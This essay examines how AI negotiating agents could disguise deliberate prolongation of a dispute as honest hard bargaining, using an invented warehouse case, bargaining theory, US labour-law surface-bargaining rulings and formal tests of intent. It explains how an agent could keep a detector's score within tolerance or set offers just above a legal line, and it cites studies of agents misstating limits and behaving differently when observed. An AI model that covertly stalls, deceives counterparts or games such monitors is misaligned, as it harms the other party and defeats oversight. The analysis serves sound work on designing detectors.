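# AI agents that imitate hard bargaining to hide deliberate conflict prolongation

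## Hard bargaining, deliberate prolongation and the detector between them

Hard bargaining means holding out for better terms while still being willing to settle. Prolongation means keeping a dispute going because the party benefits from the continuation itself, and a prolonger is an agent that does this. The other party will find the two hard to tell apart because both consist largely of rejecting offers.

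This problem now extends to AI agents, software in which a language model plans, acts and adjusts over many steps. In *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, a framework prepared for an Australian government department, Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026) expect such agents to deal increasingly with those of other organisations, where no single organisation's controls cover both sides. If one side gains from a dispute, the other will want a way to detect deliberate prolongation. But an agent that knows or guesses what the detector measures can bargain like an honest but tough negotiator while prolonging the dispute.

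In an invented case, a retailer's goods are still in a warehouse after the contract has run out, and the two companies disagree about how much the retailer owes in storage charges. Each company has an AI agent negotiating for it. The goods may stay while the talks continue, but must leave after a settlement or a breakdown. In the third week, the warehouse's agent proposes $75,000. The retailer's agent replies that $55,000 is as far as it can go and asks for a more detailed list of the charges.

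Two different retailers could have sent that reply. One has other storage available at the same price, would pay well over $55,000 if it had to, and hopes to lower the figure. The other has no other storage arranged. Short-term space would cost it an extra $4,000 a week, so it saves money every week the talks continue.

### The range of possible deals

Suppose that if the talks fail, an arbitrator will decide the dispute. Both sides expect an award of about $70,000, and arbitration would cost each of them $10,000. In this no-deal outcome, the warehouse would end up with $60,000 and the retailer would be out $80,000. Those figures are their reservation values, the worst terms each would accept rather than have no deal. Any price between them leaves both better off than arbitration would, so possible deals range from $60,000 to $80,000. A concession is a move from one's own last offer towards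 the other side's.

Reservation values change when the no-deal outcome changes, and outsiders easily misjudge them. Eric Min's *Words of War* (2025), a study of wartime negotiation, describes an artist who needs $500 for a painting to cover materials and time, but turns down $750 because they expect to find a client willing to pay $1,000. An observer who knew only about the $500 would call that obstinate. If the better client never turns up, the artist will take $500, and perhaps much less.

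The second retailer saves $40,000 if talks last ten more weeks. Even if it then goes to arbitration and loses the full $80,000, its net cost is $40,000. The warehouse would accept no less than $60,000 today, so the retailer does better by delaying than by settling at any price in the original range.

In arithmetic terms, the second retailer is a hard bargainer with an unusually good alternative, because its reservation value has dropped to $40,000. But a hard bargainer can walk away and take that alternative, whereas the second retailer's alternative is to keep talking, which it can do only while the warehouse's agent believes a deal is within reach. The warehouse would break off talks if the retailer's agent named its true limit, and it would charge for the ten weeks if the agent asked for them openly. So the second retailer has a reason to look like the first that is unrelated to getting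 a better price.

This also makes it possible to define prolongation without knowing what anyone was thinking. If the same agent would have signed at $65,000 had the replacement storage been ready, then the value of the delay kept the dispute open. This can be true even if the agent has no wish or scheme in the human sense. An agent trained simply to maximise its owner's profits could learn to stall without anyone having told it to.

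### Why honest parties delay

In the simplest theory of bargaining, honest parties never delay, which would make deliberate prolongation easy to detect. *Perfect Equilibrium in a Bargaining Model* (Rubinstein, 1982) describes two players who take turns proposing how to divide a pie. When waiting shrinks the pie and each player knows what the deal is worth to the other, the first proposer offers just enough for the other to accept at once.

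The split depends on δ, the share of its value that a gain keeps if it comes one round later. The first proposer gets 1/(1+δ) of the total gain and the other gets δ/(1+δ). With $20,000 to divide and δ at 0.9, a retailer that moves first offers about $69,500, which gives the warehouse $9,474 more than its reservation value. The warehouse could refuse and get $10,526 by making its own offer next round, but the delay would reduce the value of that gain to the same $9,474. It gains nothing by waiting, so any delay in this model would be suspicious.

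Real bargainers don't know each other's reservation values, though, and each has good reason to misstate its own. AI agents do this too. In one simulated sale in *Used Car Salesbots?* (Miceli-Barone, Belle and Cohen, 2026), a selling agent that could have gone down to $1.29 asked for $1.95 and presented that as a fair price. Since anyone can make such claims, a sensible counterpart discounts them.

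Waiting is harder to dismiss, because it costs something. *Strategic Delay in Bargaining* (Admati and Perry, 1987) models bargainers who choose how long to wait between offers, and finds equilibria (patterns of play from which neither side gains by departing) in which parties use delay to signal their relative strength. Delay can work as a signal because a party with more to gain from a deal loses more by waiting. Suppose the price will be $65,000 and each round of delay destroys a tenth of whatever a party stands to gain. A retailer whose limit is $80,000 loses $1,500 a round, while one whose limit is $68,000 loses $300. If the retailer's agent stays silent for several rounds, the warehouse can reasonably infer that the retailer's limit is fairly low.

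Cramton (1992), in *Strategic Delay in Bargaining with Two-Sided Uncertainty*, extended this to the case where neither side knows the other's valuation. In the model, two honest bargainers both begin by refusing to make an offer. As the silence lengthens, each grows more pessimistic about how much there is to gain, until the less patient one names a price. The other accepts, or waits again and makes a counter-offer, which the first accepts. Whenever a worthwhile deal exists, they reach it in at most two offers, but only after a delay that reduces its value to them. Cramton notes that this is one of a continuum of possible equilibria, so the model shows how honest bargainers can behave, not how they must. Even so, it shows that delay alone is not enough to identify deliberate prolongation.

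Silence works as a signal of a strong bargaining position because it hurts the side that stays silent. The second retailer collects $4,000 a week, so it can send the same signal at a profit.

Honest parties can also fail outright to reach a deal that would benefit both. Myerson and Satterthwaite (1983), in *Efficient Mechanisms for Bilateral Trading*, proved that when a buyer and a seller have private valuations whose ranges overlap, no bargaining procedure secures every worthwhile trade, provided that both are free to stay out and nobody subsidises them. Any procedure that gives a party a better price for claiming a worse position encourages such claims, which sometimes prevent a worthwhile deal. In their example, both valuations fall anywhere between 0 and 1 with equal likelihood, and the best possible procedure produces a trade only when the buyer's valuation exceeds the seller's by at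 least a quarter. About 44 percent of worthwhile deals therefore fail, but these are the least valuable ones and account for only about 16 percent of the total value.

Garratt and Pycia, in *Efficient Bilateral Trade*, trace the theorem to an assumption about how the parties value money, and find natural examples without that assumption in which efficient trade is possible. But nobody running a detector could safely assume that a given negotiation is one of those examples. If a negotiation collapses when both sides could have accepted a deal, the collapse is therefore weak evidence of bad faith, and hardly evidence at all if the range of acceptable deals was narrow.

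### Talks without a settlement

The reasons for wanting talks without a settlement are best documented in war, and the classic source is Fred Iklé's *How Nations Negotiate* (1964). Iklé used "side-effects" to mean consequences of talks that have nothing to do with reaching agreement. He observed that governments often dare not refuse to negotiate, because audiences at home and abroad would punish the refusal. In a passage that Min quotes, such governments "value the act of negotiating as the Pharisee values prayer", because the ceremony is what matters to them.

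Min distinguishes sincere talks, in which the parties want an agreement whether or not they reach one, from insincere talks, in which at least one party wants something else. In war, insincere parties usually want relief from outside pressure or time to regroup. Across 92 wars between states from 1823 to 2003, Min counts 189 attempts at negotiation, 49 of which directly ended the fighting.

Some of the other 140 negotiations were sincere. Min classes the July 1919 talks between Poland and Soviet Russia as sincere, for example, even though they produced no final agreement, because both delegations wanted to meet again in secret, under cover of prisoner exchanges. Thirteen months later the two countries met in Minsk during a battle for Warsaw. Both wanted to see how the battle would go, so each set preconditions it expected the other to reject, and the talks collapsed within a week. Judged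 by outcome alone, both are failed negotiations between the same parties. Min can tell them apart using the historical record, but a mediator in the room would have found that much harder.

Some of the conduct in these cases looks respectable. After China proposed terms in the border war of 1962, India spent weeks asking for technical clarifications, then denounced the proposal and went back to fighting with remobilised troops. Any one of those questions could have come from a diligent negotiator. The party that complains of stalling may also be stalling. Min recounts that during the Falklands War, Margaret Thatcher told a BBC interviewer that Argentina would drag negotiations "on and on and on" while Britain's military option got harder to use. Yet Min counts the war's two failed rounds of negotiation as insincere on both sides, because Britain used the time to get its forces to the islands.

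Pressure to negotiate makes hard bargaining and deliberate prolongation harder to tell apart. Min (2020), in *Talking While Fighting*, finds that talks are more frequent in wars after 1945 but far less predictive of the war's end. *Words of War* attributes this to outside pressure, which makes it easier for belligerents to enter talks, so their willingness to do so no longer reveals much. Stubbornness during talks isn't conclusive either, since Min (2022), in *Painful Words*, argues that belligerents negotiate obstinately to signal resolve. Commercial disputes are very different from wars, but contracts and trading platforms can also oblige parties to negotiate, so we should expect some of them to take part for show.

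Economic theory has a counterpart to Iklé's side-effects. *Perfect Equilibria in a Negotiation Model* (1995) alters Rubinstein's set-up so that the players earn something in each period of disagreement, with the amount depending on how they act during that period. Delay is then possible even between fully rational players who know everything about each other. How long it can last depends on how much they earn while they disagree, not on how patient they are. In the warehouse case, the figure that matters is therefore the $4,000 a week, which the retailer's agent will not volunteer.

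### From conduct to a flag

A prolongation detector is any method, statistical or human, of flagging suspected prolongation from conduct in a negotiation. It could be an arbitrator's checklist or a program that scans messages on a trading platform. Most conceivable designs take the record of offers, messages and timestamps, measure certain features of it, and combine them into a score. If the score exceeds a threshold, the detector flags the case, and somebody investigates it or imposes a penalty.

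Such a detector is an intent test because it infers why a party acted from what the party did. But every obvious feature has an innocent explanation.

| Feature | What it may give a prolonger | Why an honest party may show it |
|---|---|---|
| Small concessions | Talks stay alive while a deal stays out of reach | Larger steps would reveal its reservation value |
| Slow replies | Each day of silence is a day gained | Waiting signals strength, or the agent must consult its owner |
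| Withdrawn offers | Progress disappears and the parties start again | Its no-deal outcome has improved since it made the offer |
| New issues raised late | Nearly finished talks reopen | The problem surfaced only once the parties reached the details |

When an AI agent seems to be prolonging a conflict, there can be innocent explanations that don't apply to human negotiators. *Deal or No Deal?* (2017) trained agents purely to get good deals, and they often rephrased the same demand turn after turn. Their conversations with people averaged 7.2 turns, against 5.3 for agents trained to imitate human dialogue, and people often walked away with nothing rather than give in. The agents gained nothing from delay, since a failed negotiation scored zero. They had learned their tactics against a simulated partner on whom repetition worked better than it does on humans. A detector that counted repeated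 demands would have wrongly flagged them for deliberate prolongation.

So the threshold has to leave a tolerance, a range of conduct that the detector lets pass to avoid flagging too many honest parties. An invented example shows how large the tolerance may have to be. Suppose 50 of 1,000 negotiations involve a prolonger. Honest parties score 40 on average and prolongers 60, and scores in both groups are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 10. A threshold of 50 catches about 42 of the 50 prolongers but also flags about 150 honest hard bargainers, so nearly four in five flags are false positives. Raising the threshold to 60 cuts the false positives to about 22 but lets half of the prolongers through.

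Those figures assume that prolongers don't adapt their behavior to the detector. The tolerance applies to every agent, so a prolonger that can control its own score can avoid detection by staying within it. Two ideas from outside bargaining theory describe how this happens.

Evaluation awareness is a model's ability to recognise that it is being tested. Researchers have to measure this separately from whether the model acts on that recognition. A negotiating agent may not need to recognise a test if it can work out that somebody is scoring its conduct and roughly what raises the score.

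Goodhart's law holds that a measure tends to stop tracking what people chose it to measure once they use it as a target. If a detector penalises replies that take longer than 48 hours, an agent that is prolonging a dispute will start to reply after 47. The average reply time improves, but the dispute lasts as long as before.

### The missing experiment

No published experiment seems to have set an AI agent against a prolongation detector. The nearest work stops short in one of two ways.

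Some of this work tests bargaining where nobody can profit from delay. *TERMS-Bench* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) ran 13 AI agents against simulated counterparts whose reservation values and tactics the evaluators knew. One family of counterparts bargained hard, and some episodes had no range of possible deals, so the right choice was to leave without one. This setup is close to ideal for studying hard bargaining. But both sides get zero if they fail to agree, as in the simulations by Miceli-Barone and colleagues, where the agents closed at least 97.5 percent of their deals, so an agent in either study has no reason to prolong the negotiation. Adding a payment for each round without agreement would supply a reason, and it looks like a small change.

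Other work studies misconduct or disguise, but not deliberate prolongation. *Your Agent Acts Differently When You're Around* (2026) uses an AI judge to label misbehaviour in negotiations, such as announcing a deadline or final chance that nothing in the record supports, and it separates this from tough bargaining that has real grounds. That is the right distinction, but the paper applies it to whether an agent's statements are true, not to what the agent gains from delay. In *When LLM Agents Negotiate* (2026), a study of simulated supply chains, some buying agents imitate a different type of buyer, and the agents also take more rounds than theory prescribes. The study attributes the extra rounds to rough rules of thumb and gives no sign that the agents were seeking delay.

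The evidence on whether such detectors can work is therefore indirect. It comes from economics, from tests for other kinds of misbehaviour in AI models, and from law. American labour boards and courts have dealt for decades with surface bargaining, in which employers negotiate without intending to reach an agreement.

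## How labour law tells surface bargaining from hard bargaining

Under the National Labor Relations Act of 1935, American employers and unions must meet at reasonable times and bargain in good faith over wages, hours and working conditions. The National Labor Relations Board (NLRB), a federal agency, enforces the Act. If its officials find merit in a charge, an administrative law judge hears the case, the Board reviews the judge's decision, and a federal appeals court can review the Board's.

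The duty to bargain in good faith doesn't require either party to accept a proposal or make a concession. Congress added a clause saying so in 1947 to stop the National Labor Relations Board from controlling the terms of contracts, according to the Pittsburgh Post-Gazette's *Petition for a Writ of Certiorari* (2026), an employer's appeal in a similar dispute. But both parties must genuinely intend to reach agreement. In *District Hospital Partners, L.P. v. National Labor Relations Board*, a ruling for the federal appeals court in Washington, D.C., Childs (2025) contrasts lawful hard bargaining with surface bargaining, in which a party pretends to negotiate while trying to prevent any agreement.

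Surface bargaining overlaps with prolongation, and both require looking like a hard bargainer, but their aims can differ. An employer may impose its own terms once talks reach a genuine impasse, so some surface bargainers want the talks to break down, while a prolonger wants them to continue.

Since few employers admit that they don't want a contract, the Board looks at the totality of a party's conduct, both at the bargaining table and away from it. Its usual checklist comes from Atlanta Hilton and Tower, a 1984 Board decision that lists seven signs of bad faith: delaying tactics, unreasonable demands, unilateral changes to terms the parties should be bargaining over, attempts to bypass the union, negotiators without enough authority, withdrawal of provisions already agreed, and arbitrary scheduling of meetings. The Board doesn't need to find all seven, and it has no formula or written threshold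 for inferring intent from them, so its members have to use their judgement.

A careful negotiator who doesn't want a contract can still avoid most of these signs by keeping appointments, sending someone with authority to sign, and never going back on an agreed clause. Unreasonable demands are harder to give up, because they may be what prevents a deal. But the Board has the least freedom to rely on them as evidence, since the Supreme Court ruled in 1952 that it may not sit in judgement on the terms of contracts.

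### Thirty sessions at George Washington University Hospital

For more than twenty years, a local of the Service Employees International Union represented about 150 service workers at George Washington University Hospital in Washington, D.C. The workers had never gone on strike, and the two sides had negotiated each of their last two contracts within a week, without lawyers. They began negotiating the next contract in November 2016, a month before the current one expired. The hospital said the old agreement was out of date and needed rewriting. By October 2018, after thirty sessions, the two sides still had no new contract.

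Three of the hospital's proposals caused most of the trouble. The union received the first, a management-rights clause, on 6 December 2016. It would have let the hospital give union members' work to supervisors or contractors, search employees without notice, discipline them without cause, change their benefits at any time, and decide whether there was any work for the union's members. On 1 February 2017 the union accepted 22 of the clause's 26 subsections and asked for changes to the rest. Eight weeks later the hospital came back with nearly the original text, plus a promise to consider the union's "constructive suggestions" at the hospital's sole discretion.

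The next day the hospital proposed a no-strike clause and a new grievance procedure. McFerran, Kaplan and Prouty (2024) note in *District Hospital Partners, L.P. d/b/a The George Washington University Hospital*, the Board's final ruling on the case, that the no-strike clause covered even informational picketing and protests against breaches of the contract or of federal law. The grievance procedure would have replaced binding arbitration with non-binding mediation, even for dismissals. In January the hospital had offered to keep arbitration for dismissals, but it withdrew that offer in May.

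Bargaining over pay was even slower. The union made its wage proposal in April 2017, and the hospital took more than a year to counter. In the meantime, it refused to give any raises until the parties ratified a contract, and it told employees so.

The union complained in writing in May 2017 that the three proposals together showed an intent not to agree, and it filed a charge in March 2018. In June 2018 the hospital withdrew the no-strike clause but reserved the right to bring it back if the parties agreed on arbitration.

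By then an employee was circulating a petition to remove the union. On 25 October 2018 the hospital received it, signed by 81 of the 156 employees, three more than half. Twenty-seven of them signed after 11 October, when the hospital repeated that raises must wait for a contract. The day after receiving the petition, the hospital withdrew recognition from the union and cancelled all further sessions. Within another week it announced new pay rates for what it now called its non-union employees.

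An employer could have bargained just as the hospital did either because it wanted this outcome from the start or because it wanted a very favourable contract and misjudged how far the union would go.

### Two readings of one record

The administrative law judge found surface bargaining in September 2019. In April 2021 the Board reversed that decision by two votes to one. According to Childs, the majority held that the agency's lawyers had not proved that the hospital subjectively intended to frustrate agreement, and thought that the long talks and the many proposals exchanged were inconsistent with bad faith. The official summary, NLRB (2021), adds that the majority considered none of the hospital's proposals unlawful. Proskauer, a law firm, told its clients that the ruling also requires a union to test an employer's willingness to compromise by making counter-proposals, even when the employer's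 own proposals are extreme.

The Board vacated the 2021 ruling in July 2023 over a conflict of interest, without overturning its reasoning. William Emanuel, one of the two members in the majority, owned shares in a health-care mutual fund that had invested in the hospital's parent company. An ethics official concluded that his participation had violated a criminal conflict-of-interest statute.

In May 2024 a new panel reheard the case from the beginning, on the same record that the first panel had read. McFerran and Prouty found surface bargaining. Kaplan dissented because he thought the 2021 ruling should have stood, and took no position on the merits.

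| What happened | 2021 majority: hard bargaining | 2024 majority: surface bargaining |
|---|---|---|
| Thirty sessions over two years | Such long talks suggest good faith | The hospital held to its three proposals for 14 months and 24 sessions |
| The union accepted most of the management-rights clause | The parties were making progress | The hospital answered with nearly its original text |
| The parties exchanged many proposals | A party in bad faith would not have done so | The exchanges left the core of the dispute where it was |
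| The union held back counter-proposals on some points | A union must test an extreme position | A union need not keep up a charade |
| No single proposal was unlawful | The hospital was free to insist on them | Together they showed that it could not have expected agreement |

Nobody who sat on both panels changed their mind. McFerran had dissented in 2021, so of the four members who judged the merits, two found hard bargaining and two found surface bargaining. That is a poor result for a test of intent, because the verdict on the same record depended on who was reading it.

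Lawyers who advise employers had noticed that the rulings depended on who sat on the Board. Mastrony suggested in *Aggressive vs. Bad Faith Bargaining*, after the first ruling, that McFerran's dissent showed where the Board might go once President Biden had chosen new members. *Hard Bargaining or Unlawful Bargaining* (2024), a note on the second ruling by the law firm Miller Canfield, is subtitled "What A Difference A Board Member Makes". The membership has since changed again, and by October 2026 the Board had a three-to-one Republican majority, according to the National Law Review's *Supreme Court Won’t Hear Challenge to NLRB Member Removal* (2026).

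On 27 June 2025 the appeals court upheld the second ruling, but this doesn't settle which panel read the record better. Judges reviewing the Board's findings ask whether substantial evidence supports them. As Childs explains, they will not overturn the Board's choice between two fairly conflicting views, even if they would have chosen differently. If the same court had reviewed the 2021 ruling, it might have upheld that too, unless it found a legal error.

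Law360's *District Hospital Partners, L.P., et al v. NLRB* reported in August 2025 that the hospital had then asked the full court to rehear the case. The NLRB's public docket, *Universal Health Services, Inc. and George Washington University*, lists the case as closed but shows no decision on that request. Government lawyers were still relying on the June 2025 ruling a year later, so the request probably failed. The union had already waited more than seven years between its charge and that ruling.

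### The hospital's defence

The hospital said it had been testing its leverage. It called its management-rights clause a starting point, and said it had revised the clause and remained available to explain it. It pointed out that the old contract also had a no-strike clause, and that it had eventually dropped the new one. On arbitration, it argued that the union could have made an offer to find out how firm the hospital's position was.

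This argument has some merit. Honest bargainers often begin with demands they do not expect to win. When the union accepted 22 subsections in its first written reply, the hospital may reasonably have concluded that holding firm was working. The hospital also had no duty to concede anything.

Childs found the comparison with the old no-strike clause misleading. Employers usually get a promise not to strike in return for binding arbitration, and the old contract had both, but the hospital wanted the promise without the arbitration. It also gave up the no-strike clause only after the union had filed its charge, and Childs held that an employer can't erase bad faith with concessions made after legal intervention.

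The hospital also explained its retreat on dismissals by saying it had included arbitration in the January 2017 proposal by mistake. McFerran and colleagues checked this against what happened in the negotiations. The parties had specifically discussed the exception for dismissals in January. In April the hospital submitted a revised text that still contained it, and when the union pointed out the contradiction with the new grievance procedure, the hospital did nothing about it for seven weeks. An honest party can make a drafting error but would normally correct it sooner.

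### Cheap signs and the comparison that decided the case

Most of what impressed the 2021 majority is easy to do without wanting to settle. A party can attend thirty sessions, answer each proposal with another, and reword its text between meetings. The sentence about "constructive suggestions" was a revision, but the union gained nothing from it.

The 22 accepted subsections are even weaker evidence, because it was the union that accepted them, which shows that the union wanted a contract. The only evidence about the hospital here is its reply, which restored nearly everything the union had struck out.

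If the length of the talks and the volume of paper were weak evidence of good faith in the hospital's negotiation, they would be weaker still in a negotiation between AI agents. Thirty sessions use up the time of a hospital's managers and lawyers, but an AI agent could produce thirty rounds of polite counter-proposals in an afternoon for almost nothing.

McFerran and colleagues decided the case in 2024 mainly by comparing the employees' position under the hospital's proposals with their position under no contract at all. Without a contract, the hospital would still have to notify the union and bargain before changing working conditions, and the employees could strike or picket. Under the proposed contract, the hospital could change almost anything on its own, while the employees could neither strike nor take a dispute to a binding arbitrator. The employees would have had substantially fewer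 rights with the contract than without it, and the panel concluded that an employer who insists on such a package can't seriously expect the union to accept it.

The panel held that keeping the three proposals together for 14 months was bad faith by itself. It cited other signs, including the wage proposal and the retreat on dismissals, only as confirmation, and it did not rely on anything the hospital had done away from the bargaining table. It quoted an earlier court's remark that when the parties are sophisticated, their proposals may be the only evidence of bad faith.

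This amounts to comparing an offer with what the other side would get without a deal. It has an advantage over counting meetings because a party can pass only by offering better terms, not by being busy or courteous.

A single offer below the other side's no-deal outcome is weak evidence of bad faith, because an honest party may make one to get the price down. In the warehouse dispute, the honest retailer's agent offered $55,000 for that reason, although arbitration would leave the warehouse $60,000. Such an offer becomes suspicious if the party keeps to it long after learning that the other side would do better without a deal. The hospital knew this by May 2017 at the latest, when the union's letter set out its objection, and it maintained all three proposals for another year.

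Labour law also makes it unusually easy to compare an offer with the employees' no-deal outcome, because much of that outcome is set out in a statute that both sides can read. In a commercial dispute, the no-deal outcome depends on private facts, such as what a lawsuit would cost or whether another buyer is waiting. A party that wanted to get its opponent flagged could therefore exaggerate how well it would do without a deal, making a fair offer seem worse than no deal.

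### Can proposals alone prove bad faith?

The Pittsburgh Post-Gazette negotiated with its newsroom union for more than three years before declaring an impasse in 2020 and imposing new terms. It had asked for wide control over subcontracting, working hours, health insurance and layoffs. The National Labor Relations Board (NLRB) found that the newspaper had bargained in bad faith, and a federal appeals court upheld the finding in November 2025. According to the NLRB's summary, the court agreed that the employees would have had more rights with no contract than under the newspaper's combined proposals.

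In its petition to the Supreme Court, the Pittsburgh Post-Gazette argued that when the Board infers bad faith from proposals alone, it is judging the terms of contracts, which Congress set out to prevent in 1947. The newspaper cited Cincinnati Newspaper Guild, a 1991 decision by the Washington court that later ruled against the hospital. In that decision, the court said a bargaining position is only evidence of bad faith and needs other evidence to support it. The newspaper also had a reason for its demands, since it was losing money and wanted the flexibility to become an all-digital publication.

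That reason matters for anyone who wants to turn the comparison with the no-deal outcome into a detector. A newspaper that could not survive without these powers would have to insist on them, however little they left the union. If no contract it could afford was better for the employees than no contract at all, then no deal was possible and its persistence was honest, but the detector would still flag it.

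The government answered that the Board judges the whole package rather than condemning any single proposal. If the package would leave employees worse off than no contract, the Board infers that the employer isn't trying to agree. NLRB's *Brief for the Federal Respondent in Opposition* (2026) distinguishes the 1991 case because the employer there wanted more control over one aspect of pay and did not try to strip the union of its bargaining role. The brief dates from June 2026, under President Trump, so the government has defended the comparison with no contract under presidents of both parties.

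The brief also describes stronger evidence against the newspaper. After declaring an impasse, the newspaper imposed some terms that were better for employees than those in its "last, best, and final offer". This contradicts its claim that it had nothing left to concede, although a hard bargainer may also bluff about its limit.

The Supreme Court left the question open. Campbell (2026), in *Justices Turn Away Case Over NLRB Remedies And Review*, reported on 5 October that the justices had declined to hear an appeal, apparently the newspaper's. Such a refusal does not decide the merits.

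### Offers just above the line

After the 2025 ruling, the law firm Proskauer told its clients that the Board considers whether an employer's proposals would leave employees worse off than if they had no union, and that no-strike clauses are usually acceptable alongside a meaningful way to resolve disputes. An honest employer can use this sound advice to avoid being wrongly found to bargain in bad faith. But it also shows a dishonest employer roughly where the line is, who can then write proposals to pass the test.

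In the warehouse dispute, the line is at $60,000. If the retailer that profits from delay offers $60,500 and stays there, the offer passes, because the warehouse would do slightly better by accepting than by going to arbitration. But the warehouse expects an award of about $70,000 and hopes for a price near that, so it will probably refuse for a while, and every week of refusal saves the retailer $4,000.

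The retailer does take a risk, because the warehouse might accept. Suppose the chance of this is one in ten, and that otherwise the talks last ten more weeks and end in arbitration. The delay and arbitration together would cost the retailer $40,000 net, as before. Its expected cost is now 0.1 × $60,500 + 0.9 × $40,000, or $42,050. Passing the test has cost it $2,050, while the delay is worth up to $40,000. If the warehouse were certain to accept, passing would cost $20,500 and there would be no delay. So the test deters a prolonger somewhat, but how much depends on the other side's willingness to take a poor deal.

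Raising the line doesn't help much. If the detector required every offer to leave the warehouse at least $5,000 better off than arbitration, the prolonger could move to $65,000 and wait there. The detector would flag an honest retailer with a limit of $62,000 for refusing a price it can't afford. In labour law, a higher line would also force employers to make concessions, which the 1947 clause rules out.

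The Board's standard, "substantially fewer rights", is imprecise, so an employer can't be sure how close to the line is safe. This uncertainty discourages offers designed to sit just above the line, but honest employers face it too. The imprecision also brings back the difficulty that split the two panels. The comparison was easy in the hospital's case because it offered almost nothing in return for the rights it wanted the union to give up. If it had added a decent pay rise, someone would have had to decide how much pay makes up for the loss of arbitration, and two panels could again have disagreed about the same record.

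## Why imitation weakens tests of intent

The two panels judging intent in the hospital case read the same record but disagreed about what the hospital had wanted. Under the legal philosopher Antony Duff's definition, which *Model-Free RL Agents Demonstrate System 1-Like Intentionality* (2025) applies to AI, someone intends a result if they want it, believe that their act might bring it about, and act because of that belief. The definition doesn't require a plan, so even a simple agent that learns by trial and error which acts are rewarded might qualify.

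A record of offers doesn't show what an agent wants or believes. An intent test therefore depends on whether the agent would have acted differently if its act had not prolonged the dispute.

### Calculating an intention

*Towards Formal Definitions of Blameworthiness, Intention, and Moral Responsibility* (Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner, 2018) defines intent precisely enough to calculate. It assumes an agent that assigns probabilities to the results of each available act, values each result with a number called its utility, and chooses the act with the highest expected utility. Roughly, such an agent intends an outcome if it would have acted differently had its act not affected that outcome.

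*The Reasons that Agents Act* (Ward, MacDermott and colleagues, 2024) builds on this. In its version, an agent intends an outcome if some other act would have been at least as good for the agent, had that act been certain to bring about the same outcome.

In the warehouse dispute, suppose the retailer's agent can sign at $65,000 today or hold out for ten more weeks. The prolonging retailer would save $40,000 on storage before losing $80,000 in arbitration. The honest retailer doesn't need the storage and holds out because it expects to lower the price to $62,000. Now suppose the warehouse guarantees that the goods can stay for ten weeks at the current price even if the retailer signs.

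| Net cost to the retailer | Hold out for ten weeks | Sign now | Sign now, with the guarantee |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prolonging retailer | $40,000 | $65,000 | $25,000 |
| Honest retailer | $62,000 | $65,000 | $65,000 |

If the storage were guaranteed, the prolonging retailer would do better by signing, so it was holding out for the storage. The honest retailer would still hold out, because it would sign today only if someone guaranteed the $62,000 price. It therefore intended to get the lower price.

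Let U(a) be the expected utility of the agent's action a, and let U(b; Yₐ) be the expected utility of an alternative b when the outcome Y takes the value that a would have given it. The agent intended Y if U(a) ≤ U(b; Yₐ) and no smaller set of outcomes would satisfy the inequality. The second condition excludes side effects. In an example from Ward and colleagues, Bob burns down his garage for the insurance money and destroys Alice's car in the process. Even if the car were certain to be destroyed anyway, Bob would still want to burn down the garage, so he didn't intend to destroy the car.

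Ward and colleagues also fix a flaw in the older definition of intent, under which an agent intends an outcome only if it is the best one that could follow from its act. Suppose a court closure might freeze the warehouse dispute for a year, whatever the retailer's agent does. A year of cheap storage would be the best outcome for the retailer, which wants to prolong the dispute. The older definition would imply that the agent intended the frozen year, which it could not influence, rather than the ten weeks it gained by stalling.

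Even with a good definition of intent, the tester has to choose which alternatives to compare the act with. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner describe a man who chooses between two jobs that pay the same and takes the one that will impress his girlfriend. He intended both to earn money and to impress her if the alternative was not working, but only to impress her if the alternative was the other job. An agent that stalls for both a lower price and cheap storage presents the same difficulty. The most useful comparison is probably with an agent that haggles just as hard after moving its goods out, because the two cases differ only in the storage.

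### Changing the situation to see what the agent does

The calculation requires the agent's utilities and beliefs, which its opponent doesn't know. Ward and colleagues therefore offer a second version based on behaviour alone. The tester changes the environment so that an outcome will happen whatever the agent does, then checks whether the agent behaves differently.

In one test of intent, a user described a possible heart attack to GPT-4, an OpenAI model, and asked about chewing aspirin. GPT-4 told the user to call an ambulance and not treat themselves. When the user added that an ambulance was on its way, GPT-4 recommended the aspirin. It changed its advice once the user was sure to get medical help, which is evidence that its first answer was intended to get them that help.

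Ward and colleagues prove that the two versions agree when the agent responds optimally to every change and switches to another act only if it gains by doing so. The proof also assumes that the tester and the agent have the same beliefs about what causes what. That assumption failed in another of their trials, in which GPT-4 translated French instructions for making an explosive but refused when the user added that they already knew how to make it. Applied naively, the test implies that GPT-4 had intended to teach the user. Ward and colleagues think the added sentence may instead have alerted GPT-4 to what the text was about, or made it give more weight to avoiding harm.

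A similar mistake is easy to make in a negotiation. The warehouse's guarantee changes the retailer's incentive to delay, but it may also suggest that the warehouse is desperate for a deal. An honest retailer might then hold out longer, or it might see the guarantee as a friendly gesture and concede.

One safeguard is to also change details that shouldn't affect the agent's offers. The *Frontier AI Trends Report* from UK AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, describes varying six strategic features of a scenario, such as whether anyone is monitoring the AI, and six non-strategic ones, such as the date. If changing the date shifts a bargaining agent's offers as much as removing the gain from delay does, the response to removing that gain is poor evidence that the agent was deliberately prolonging the conflict.

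Agents can also have several reasons to stall at once. For example, delay might save the retailer storage costs and also let it keep $65,000 in cash while borrowing is expensive. If either gain alone is enough to justify stalling, the prolonger will still stall when the tester removes the storage savings, and so will pass the test. The definition by Ward and colleagues can handle this by letting the tester fix a set of outcomes together, but the tester has to know which outcomes to include.

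Aditya and Gerson, in *Why Did My Model Do That?*, encountered this problem with Kimi K2.5, a Chinese language model. They asked it to improve a fundraising email for a company whose files showed that its main client was using its product to monitor an ethnic minority in Myanmar. The model raised concerns with the investors in 65 percent of runs. Removing the ethical content from the files lowered this to 35 percent, and the rate approached zero only when they removed several possible motives together. Moving the story from Myanmar to Sweden made no difference until they had removed other motives, so a tester who tried only that change would have wrongly concluded that the country was irrelevant.

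The tester also needs to be able to run the agent again. *Towards Responsible AI* (2025) proposes a method for investigating an agent after the fact, which starts by checking whether the agent had enough influence over the outcome. If the evidence is inconclusive, the method generates similar scenarios until there is enough evidence for a conclusion or the investigator reaches a set limit. The owner can run the agent on these scenarios, but the other party to a dispute usually can't.

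### When the agent doubts the change

Even if the warehouse actually offers the guarantee, the retailer's agent may fear that the warehouse will break it and order the goods out once the agent has signed. If the agent thinks the warehouse will keep its word with probability p, signing has an expected cost of $65,000 − p × $40,000, while holding out still costs $40,000. Signing is cheaper only if p is above 62.5 percent. Below that, the agent keeps stalling, and the tester wrongly concludes that it wasn't after the delay.

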